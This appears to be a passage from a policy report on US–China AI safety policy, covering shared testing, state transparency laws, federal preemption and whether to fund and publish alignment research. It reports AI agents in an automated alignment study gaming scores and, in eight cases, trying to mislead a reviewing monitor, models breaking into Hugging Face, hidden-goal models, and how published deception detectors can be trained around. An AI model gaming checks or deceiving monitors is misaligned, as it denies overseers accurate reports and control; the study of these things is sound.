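Bessent expects the American and Chinese governments to exchange testing methods. If China is a sincere partner, each side could repeat the other's tests and learn about dangers it had overlooked. If it is a rival, the United States should share methods for measuring safeguards and containing agents, but withhold the questions and tasks that measure hacking or biological ability, because a developer can train a model on those. Ten governments, not including China, already exchange methods through the International Network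 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices for measuring AI systems. Chinese laboratories can already read it, so formally exchanging the same material would reveal very little.

Published results could also help a rival. If CAISI reports that a Chinese model is easy to hijack, its developer learns what to fix. Under Sheehan's rule of thumb for sharing safety techniques, Americans should usually welcome that fix, particularly when the model runs inside American products. The exception is a detailed account of how an American model's safeguards fail, because it would help anyone trying to break them. The testers can give those details to the developer and publish only the scores.

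If the government restricted a Chinese model based on classified tests, American businesses and allied governments would have to take its word that the reason was security and not protection of American companies. Beijing would certainly call it protectionism. The former official in Just Security therefore recommends standing joint assessments with allies, like the one of Kimi K3. Britain's AISI was well placed to help with that one because it had published mostly about American models until this year, which made it hard to accuse it of singling out China.

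The United States can check some of China's safety claims for itself, as long as Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If a company says its new model refuses to help make weapons, CAISI can download the model and test it. It cannot test the models that Chinese laboratories keep private, which matter most in a race. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, American testers will lose much of their ability to evaluate Chinese AI, and an exchange of test results between the two governments will become more valuable and harder to verify.

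## Transparency laws for frontier developers

CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees, and no federal law requires the developer to tell the public what it knows about the model's dangers. Transparency laws fill part of this gap by requiring companies to publish their safety rules, follow them, and report serious incidents to officials. They don't restrict what companies build or release. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had such laws, and Congress had passed none.

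Opponents say rules like these slow American companies while Chinese ones race ahead. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws on that ground.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 50,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that threshold in about 23 days. Most of the duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

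A large developer must write, publish and obey a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful supervision, or evade control. The framework has to explain which abilities the company treats as dangerous, what it does when a model has them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and can change them if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

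A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It can do so on the day of release, so the law creates no waiting period. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

All frontier developers have to report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Four kinds of event qualify:

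- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from one of the catastrophic risks defined in the law
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for missing a report, misleading the public about its risks, or breaking its own framework.

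The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or violating the law, they can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the company. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Engineers in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

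### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's SB 53. The final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording.

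Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the only one of the three laws to require yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027, audits a year later |
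| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

New York also requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and share the office's running costs. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature, whereas California's legislature has to approve any new duty. People who worry that a first law will lead to more regulation therefore have more reason to object to New York's law than to California's.

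### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of the first violation of SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high hacking ability, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The California attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. There has been no sign of a penalty since.

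This dispute shows a weakness in SB 53, which punishes companies for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise vague wording. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". New York requires companies to describe their precautions "in detail", which may help somewhat.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No one has reported any injuries or damage close to $1 billion. The attack fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, then asked California to strengthen the law, although it had opposed an earlier state bill in 2024. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's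 security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both legal grounds apply to any company.

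Nobody outside California's state government can count the reports that companies have filed under SB 53, because the law exempts those reports from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027.

### The case that state laws help China

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override burdensome state laws, partly so that China would not benefit from American companies having to comply with them. Later that spring House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the push for a Senate version, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Trump then made the argument about competition official policy in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), as the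 order is titled, describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation.

A careful opponent of the state laws can object to their combined effect without claiming that SB 53 alone will lose the race with China. The US lead is a matter of months, and fifty legislatures can each add a rule that seems to impose little burden, while none of them considers the total. A state senator gets the credit for protecting local voters, but the whole country bears the loss if the lead shrinks. Chinese developers deal with one national government, which has its own rules but can relax them quickly.

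Opponents can also point out that the rules are already expanding. Illinois added audits about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for more legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Federal attempts to override the states

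Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called *preemption*. An executive order cannot do this by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this point against every federal attempt at preemption since the order.

The order therefore works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would replace conflicting state ones.

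The order's main example of a bad law is not a transparency law but Colorado's law on important decisions such as hiring, which Scott Alexander contrasted with rules for a few large developers. But the order also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and a challenge to SB 53 would probably make that argument. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had both sued but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

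Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in Congress. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described their first draft in June, and they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require frameworks, independent audits and incident reports nationwide (Shumaker, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers in those areas. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who has proposed a transparency law in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

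The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which makes broad preemption much less likely. On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

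The Democrats will have neither the 60 Senate votes that most bills need nor enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opening for light rules that address the main concerns. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14365 and its task force remain in place. For the next two years, therefore, the state laws will most likely stay in force while the Justice Department looks for one it can defeat in court.

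### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check whether the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method.

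The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. If a company copied the accord's commitments into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking them.

The accord also weakens the objection to state laws. Its signatories have accepted outside audits, the most demanding requirement in any of the three states' laws. They can still object to the details of the Illinois law, since publishing an audit's findings is harder on a company than hiring its own auditor and keeping the findings private. But it is hard for them to argue that audits themselves would make the United States lose the race.

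### What the laws cost

SB 53 mostly requires developers to write documents, and it does not prescribe any particular test. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Complying should therefore cost well below the 1 to 2 percent of training costs that Alexander guessed for a larger package of rules. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the largest companies. If anything, the fines look too small to change what a company does.

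None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A developer could still delay its own release, for instance by promising in its framework to complete a test first. It can avoid the delay by changing the framework and explaining why, but the public would then see that it had dropped a precaution to save time.

Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned at a December debate that conflicting state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. His examples were online safety laws, some of which require age checks but restrict the data companies need to perform them. He was most worried about small businesses, which the frontier laws mostly do not cover.

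California has continued to attract AI investment since SB 53 took effect. According to the Los Angeles Times, an August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper describes this both as about 90 percent of the national total and as three times the total for all other states combined, which would be 75 percent. The continued investment does not prove that the law was harmless, because both companies were based in San Francisco long before it passed.

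Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to act on them. If it doesn't, California's law will eventually burden developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

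Audits are harder to carry out than paperwork, mainly because few people can judge whether a developer's safeguards work. An unqualified auditor may also give false reassurance. Illinois has left a year between the start of its law and the first audits, which gives the profession some time to grow. CAISI and the companies will also need these few experts, so the audit rule is better described as low-regret than no-regret.

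### One rule or fifty

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes the objection itself in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that governments have come to believe in a "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country can give up safety oversight to gain security through dominance in AI. He thinks they are wrong to expect a lasting lead, faster innovation or greater security from this. AI capabilities spread between countries within months, and clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. Deregulation also makes propaganda tools and help with biological weapons easier to obtain, and in the long run makes it more likely that somebody will deploy a system nobody can control. Every country therefore ends up less safe, as in the race models.

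His point about security is the most convincing of the three because it does not depend on China's goodwill. A criminal can misuse a badly protected American model whether or not China is racing. His point about the lead is weaker. He relies on test scores showing that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, but CAISI's later measurements still put Chinese models several months behind. And if the lead is short, a hawk can reply that losing a few weeks matters more.

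Abiri's argument is also about removing rules altogether. Someone can accept all of it and still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, since a patchwork costs more than any single law in it. How much more depends on how much the laws overlap. In an invented example, complying with the strictest state's law costs a developer $5 million a year, and filing the same material elsewhere costs another $200,000 per state. If all fifty states passed laws but none required anything beyond the strictest, the total would be about $15 million a year. If each state demanded its own tests and reports, at $5 million apiece, it would be $250 million. For a company training a $25 billion model, the lower total is 0.06 percent of the training cost and the higher one is 1 percent. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the same totals are 3 percent and 50 percent of revenue.

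The current laws are fairly cheap to comply with, because a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor can satisfy most of the duties in all three states with the same documents. New York's changes should ease compliance across states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California and New York can also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

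The argument against a patchwork of state laws therefore supports replacing them with a federal law that does the same job, not removing them without a replacement, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Without the state laws, companies would still face the older general laws that Bonta is using against OpenAI, which are much less specific about what a developer has to do.

### What China can read, and what it can't

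The state laws formally cover Chinese developers. Crowell & Moring notes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, and publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. Alibaba easily passes the revenue threshold. But outsiders can't readily check how many operations a Chinese developer used to train a model, and a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with little property in the country. In practice, American developers will probably carry most of the burden, though it isn't heavy.

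Chinese officials and engineers can read everything that American companies publish under the laws. A company's framework describes which dangers it looks for and how it decides what to do about them. China could use this to improve its own rules if it sincerely wants to cooperate, and would learn little from it about how to train a better model. Some of these disclosures may also help American companies, because foreign buyers can compare their risk assessments with whatever Chinese competitors have released. Experts in China similarly argued that their own safety framework would win trust abroad.

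Details of a weakness are more sensitive, so SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports stay confidential, and the public sees only anonymised totals. There are so few frontier developers, though, that if a year has only one serious incident, a reader may be able to guess which company had it. The law protects whistleblowers who take their concerns to officials or managers, not to the press, so this protection does not expose secrets to China.

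A larger risk is that Chinese hackers steal the confidential reports. From 2027, a financial regulator in New York and emergency agencies in California and Illinois will hold accounts of what went wrong inside American laboratories, and state offices are probably easier targets than the laboratories. The California and New York statutes require officials to limit access, and the agencies could reduce the damage further by keeping the most sensitive material on paper or on computers with no internet connection. The risk of theft is also a reason for having a single federal office, even for someone unworried about compliance costs.

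These losses are small, and the laws give American officials information they would otherwise lack. Government tests mostly concern models close to release, while the quarterly summaries cover what developers do with their models internally, where the most capable ones appear first. That information helps prevent accidents at home whatever China intends. If China is a rival, it also helps officials judge whether the leading laboratories are in control of the systems on which the American lead depends. But the information may not reach Washington. New York's office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas California lists only incident reports and whistleblowers' reports as documents its officials may forward.

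The definition of a critical safety incident has a gap that should especially trouble hawks. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, neither California's law nor New York's would require the developer to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. An amendment could require a confidential report of any theft of a frontier model's weights. This would put almost no burden on honest companies, and it would be most valuable if the people who distrust China are right.

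## Funding and publishing alignment research

A transparency law can make a developer describe its precautions, but the description is of little use if nobody knows which precautions work. Alignment research, which includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), tries to find out. The US government has to decide whether to fund this research and, separately, whether to let the results be published. China hardly matters to the funding decision, because a Chinese rival would gain nothing from unpublished American research unless it stole the results. Nearly all of the Chinese component, $D_r$, comes from publishing.

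### What the government pays for

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised a research programme on interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set) and robustness against people who try to make a model misbehave. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened the programme in June 2026 as AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the armed forces need systems they can rely on in life-or-death situations, and companies neglect the necessary research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Companies also have a reason to leave safety research for civilian uses to others, because a company that publishes a way to make models safer helps its competitors as much as itself.

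DARPA's planned funding is small. The agency expected to fund several university projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to its *Request for Information* (2026). The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing power, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's website. Six projects at that price would cost $9 million. Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's first call, but the website listed no active projects in August. The second round adds a fourth topic, how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

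The NSF spends over $700 million a year on all AI research, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, which gives no separate figure for alignment. In 2023 it started a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, funded partly by philanthropists. Other federal commitments are much larger. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in government-backed science, while its science adviser confirmed that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

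Britain's AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners that included Canada, Amazon and Anthropic. By early 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. Open Philanthropy, a private donor, planned to spend about $40 million on one call for technical safety research in 2025. The AI companies probably spend more than any of these funders, but they do not publish totals.

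Ten times the estimated cost of AI Forge would be $90 million a year, less than half a percent of the lowest price Alexander expected for training GPT-6. Researchers are harder to find than money. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. University grants help because they fund student training as well as papers.

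AI Forge's rules make the shortage slightly worse. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and foreign participants in other roles, such as a Chinese doctoral student in Ohio, need official approval before their team presents its proposal. The results then come out under a permissive open-source licence, so an engineer at Alibaba can use them freely. The restrictions have some purpose, since the programme gives its researchers access to powerful models and computing, but they don't keep the results from China.

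Federal funding for alignment research is worthwhile for its domestic benefits alone, whatever China intends. A modest programme costs little and may prevent accidents in American laboratories. The money could still be wasted if officials funded work that companies would do anyway, or ordinary product development labelled as safety research.

### When safety work makes a better product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method to have found commercial use. People choose the better answer from each of many pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model trains to produce answers that the second model rates highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. They wanted a way to give a system goals that people can recognise but cannot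 write as a formula.

OpenAI later applied RLHF to language models. In 2022 it reported that human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, came out later that year, and the method became a standard step in building chatbots. A rival that copied the method to make its models safer would also have got a much better product.

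RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary, describes several ways in which safety research can help a competitor:

- **Direct use.** RLHF can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as to support freedom and equality.
- **Repurposing.** Developers can train models on hacking tests, which is why CAISI should keep its own private.
- **Insight.** In a few cases, discoveries about the inner workings of models have inspired more efficient designs, which are most useful to developers who are short of chips.
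- **Confidence.** A country with better "seatbelts and brakes" may drive faster, for instance by putting a somewhat safer but still unreliable model into a weapon.

Publishing alignment research gives a competitor less when the research mainly detects faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Finding a hidden goal does not make a model better at programming, but a developer who can rule out such goals may be willing to use the model in more places.

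Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has planned a similar competition. Some teams will produce deceptive models, and others will have to show that interpretability tools can catch them without knowing in advance what to look for. This is a demanding test because a tool that finds only the faults its makers planted may miss real ones.

### Automated alignment researchers

Fixing a fault usually helps a competitor more than finding one does. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find fixes themselves. The Anthropic study covered ten known failures that have public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and making claims that a source does not support.

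For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents read each other's results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

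The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

$\text{share closed} = \dfrac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$

A model that was honest in 40 percent of cases before training and 85 percent afterwards has closed 45 points of a 60-point gap, or 75 percent. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. Closing 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests produces an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

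According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

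Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six people's ideas closed 20 percent on average. This comparison overstates the difference, because Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. The people also could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck.

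Excluding chips, the agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The agents also needed supervision, and monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported.

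In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best method closed 65 percent of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full process, had closed 72 percent. If results like this hold up, alignment training could take so little effort that even a developer in a hurry would do it. But the experiment measured only the ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement survives further training on other tasks. The approach also cannot fix failures that nobody has learned to measure, which may be the most dangerous.

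Anthropic published the code so that others could align their own models. Chen and colleagues had already run it for a week on an Alibaba Qwen model and a Zhipu GLM model, and reduced all ten failures at once. Chinese developers can now do the same with their own agents. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is safer and sells better. Someone could presumably also replace the honesty tests with programming tests and have the agents search for ways to improve ability, but a large developer is unlikely to learn much from half an hour of training on one chip.

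### The case for publishing

Americans benefit when Chinese models fail less often, even if the developers only wanted a better product. American products contain those models, and the effects of an accident in China could cross borders.

There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

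Publishing also improves the research. Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's code, try it on failures the company did not choose, and look for damage that its three tests of general ability would miss. If a company keeps a safety method to itself, nobody else can check whether it works, and the company has a commercial reason to conclude that it does.

Because the field is small, secrecy would also make scarce researchers repeat each other's work. Many of them work with Chinese colleagues. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. Automated researchers may ease the shortage, but they also depend on published work. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' survey of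 earlier research in one experiment on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent. The experiment compared single runs, so this result is only suggestive.

### The case against

RLHF is evidence for the first objection, that publishing safety research speeds up Chinese products. The nuclear precedent also suggests that a Chinese army that trusted its AI more might use it in more dangerous places. American officials later declined to share nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it trusted its control over them.

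The second objection is that anyone who wants to defeat a published safeguard can study it. If a developer publishes how it detects deception, a careless or hostile developer can train a model until the detector no longer flags it, without making the model honest. Criminals can look for requests that a published filter does not cover.

In computer security, a good defence is generally expected to survive publication. The main American encryption standard is public, and experts trust it because so many people have failed to break it. But a published cipher is still protected by its secret key, and most AI safeguards have nothing comparable. For now, publishing a safeguard's general method and withholding the details of the version in use is a reasonable compromise.

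### A break-even calculation

Sheehan's example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable can help to weigh these arguments. Let $H$ be the harm that Americans expect each year from failures of Chinese models. Let $q$ be the share of the safety gain that Chinese developers would achieve in practice, and $k$ the yearly loss to the United States if Chinese models became 1 percent more capable. Publishing the technique is then worth

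$D_r = 0.25\,qH - 2k$

and it breaks even when $k = qH/8$. In the table, $H$ is 100 and the values of $q$ and $k$ are invented. A sincere partner applies the whole technique. A fast follower applies most of it, because dependable products sell. An instrumental rival takes the extra ability and is careless about the rest.

| Reading of China | $q$ | Break-even $k$ | Assumed $k$ | Value of publishing |
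|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere partner | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1 | +23 |
| Fast follower | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | +12 |
| Instrumental rival | 0.4 | 5 | 8 | −6 |

Sheehan would probably share such a technique even with a rival. In this example he is right only if $k$ is below 5, meaning that each extra percent of Chinese capability does the United States less than a twentieth of the harm it expects from Chinese failures. Someone who thinks that a serious Chinese accident is very unlikely and that the race is close will put $k$ above 5 and should oppose publication.

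Publishing the technique could still be a no-regret measure if the domestic benefits from outside checking and use by other American developers were worth at least 6. A higher ratio of safety to capability would also help. Against this rival, a technique needs 20 points of safety for every point of capability to break even, and Sheehan's has 12.5. A method that only detects faults might have a much higher ratio.

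RAND concedes that China's skilled researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually. Early discovery shortens both the period in which publication does good and the period in which it does harm, so it makes the formula's result smaller without changing its sign. RAND adds that a lead of only a few months could matter a great deal if progress at the top laboratories speeds up, which would raise $k$.

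If making a model 2 percent more capable is equivalent to giving it 2 percent more computing power, then by Alexander's conversion, publishing the technique would shorten the American lead by three to six days compared with keeping it secret. American developers would use the technique too, so the lead would be about the same as if nobody had invented it.

### What rivals can work on together

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rival countries could share with the least risk. For each of four areas of work, they considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm.

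*Verification* means checking that a claim about an AI system is true, for example that a training run used no more computing power than its developer declared. Such checks mostly confirm what a country has already said, so a rival seldom learns from them how to build better models. But an inspector in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a rival that helped to write the checking software could plant a flaw that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws in it.

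*Protocols* are written procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or a standard for what a company's safety framework should cover. They record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The main danger is that governments and companies will use them to favour their own industries, as they often do with international standards.

*Infrastructure* includes shared software and computers. Sharing general testing software, like Britain's Inspect, reveals little. Sharing computers is riskier because a partner can use the chips for something else, and jointly built systems could contain hidden flaws.

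*Evaluations* measure what a model can do, and the risk of sharing them depends on what they test. Two countries could safely compare how often their models give false or biased answers, or how well the models work in different languages. A test of hacking ability could reveal secrets about a country's defences. The techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model are also sensitive, because developers can use them directly. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks.

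Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, but they do not rule out the other two. They assessed the risks of cooperation and not its benefits, so their ranking does not show where cooperation would prevent the most harm. The four areas also leave out new training methods, where the example of RLHF makes the question hardest.

RAND similarly advises Americans to avoid technical collaboration and talk instead about risk management, incident reporting and which AI abilities should cause alarm. It thinks Americans could learn something from these talks, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate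 agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in 2024, before Trump cancelled the Biden order that supplied many of the American passages.

### What to publish, share or keep secret

Most alignment research can be public. A smaller part is useful to trusted developers and testers but would help a rival too much if published, and a few things should stay secret.

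| Treatment | Research that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Ways to detect faults, general testing software, incident definitions, fixes for well-known failures | Large safety gain, and outsiders can check the work |
| Restricted sharing | New training methods that also make models clearly more capable, and studies of how detectors fail | American developers and allied testers get most of the benefit |
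| Secrecy | Hacking and biological test tasks, ways to bring out dangerous abilities, details of safeguards in use | A rival or criminal could use them directly |

Anthropic's automated researchers belong in the first row, since the failures were well known and the fixes used mostly published ideas. RLHF would probably have belonged in the second if anyone in 2017 had foreseen ChatGPT, but nobody could have been sure of that from a demonstration of a robot doing a backflip. Officials will make similar mistakes about new methods. When they are in doubt, a limited delay in publication, perhaps of six months, is sensible because it gives American developers time to use a method and learn how much it adds. The delay also postpones the safety benefit and outside checking, so it should have a fixed end date.

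Restricted sharing requires a group small enough to keep the research secret. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already lets leading developers exchange sensitive information about threats, and CAISI could bring in government testers and Britain's AISI. University researchers are harder to include because their careers depend on publishing.

AI Forge avoids the problem because DARPA expects every project to release its results under an open-source licence. This is a good default for universities and agrees with a directive that Ronald Reagan signed in 1985, under which the results of basic research should remain unrestricted unless national security requires classification. DARPA should decide on any exceptions before it awards the money, because nobody can withdraw a method once others have downloaded it, and students should not learn partway through a doctorate that their thesis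 is secret.

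## How American safety practice reaches Chinese developers

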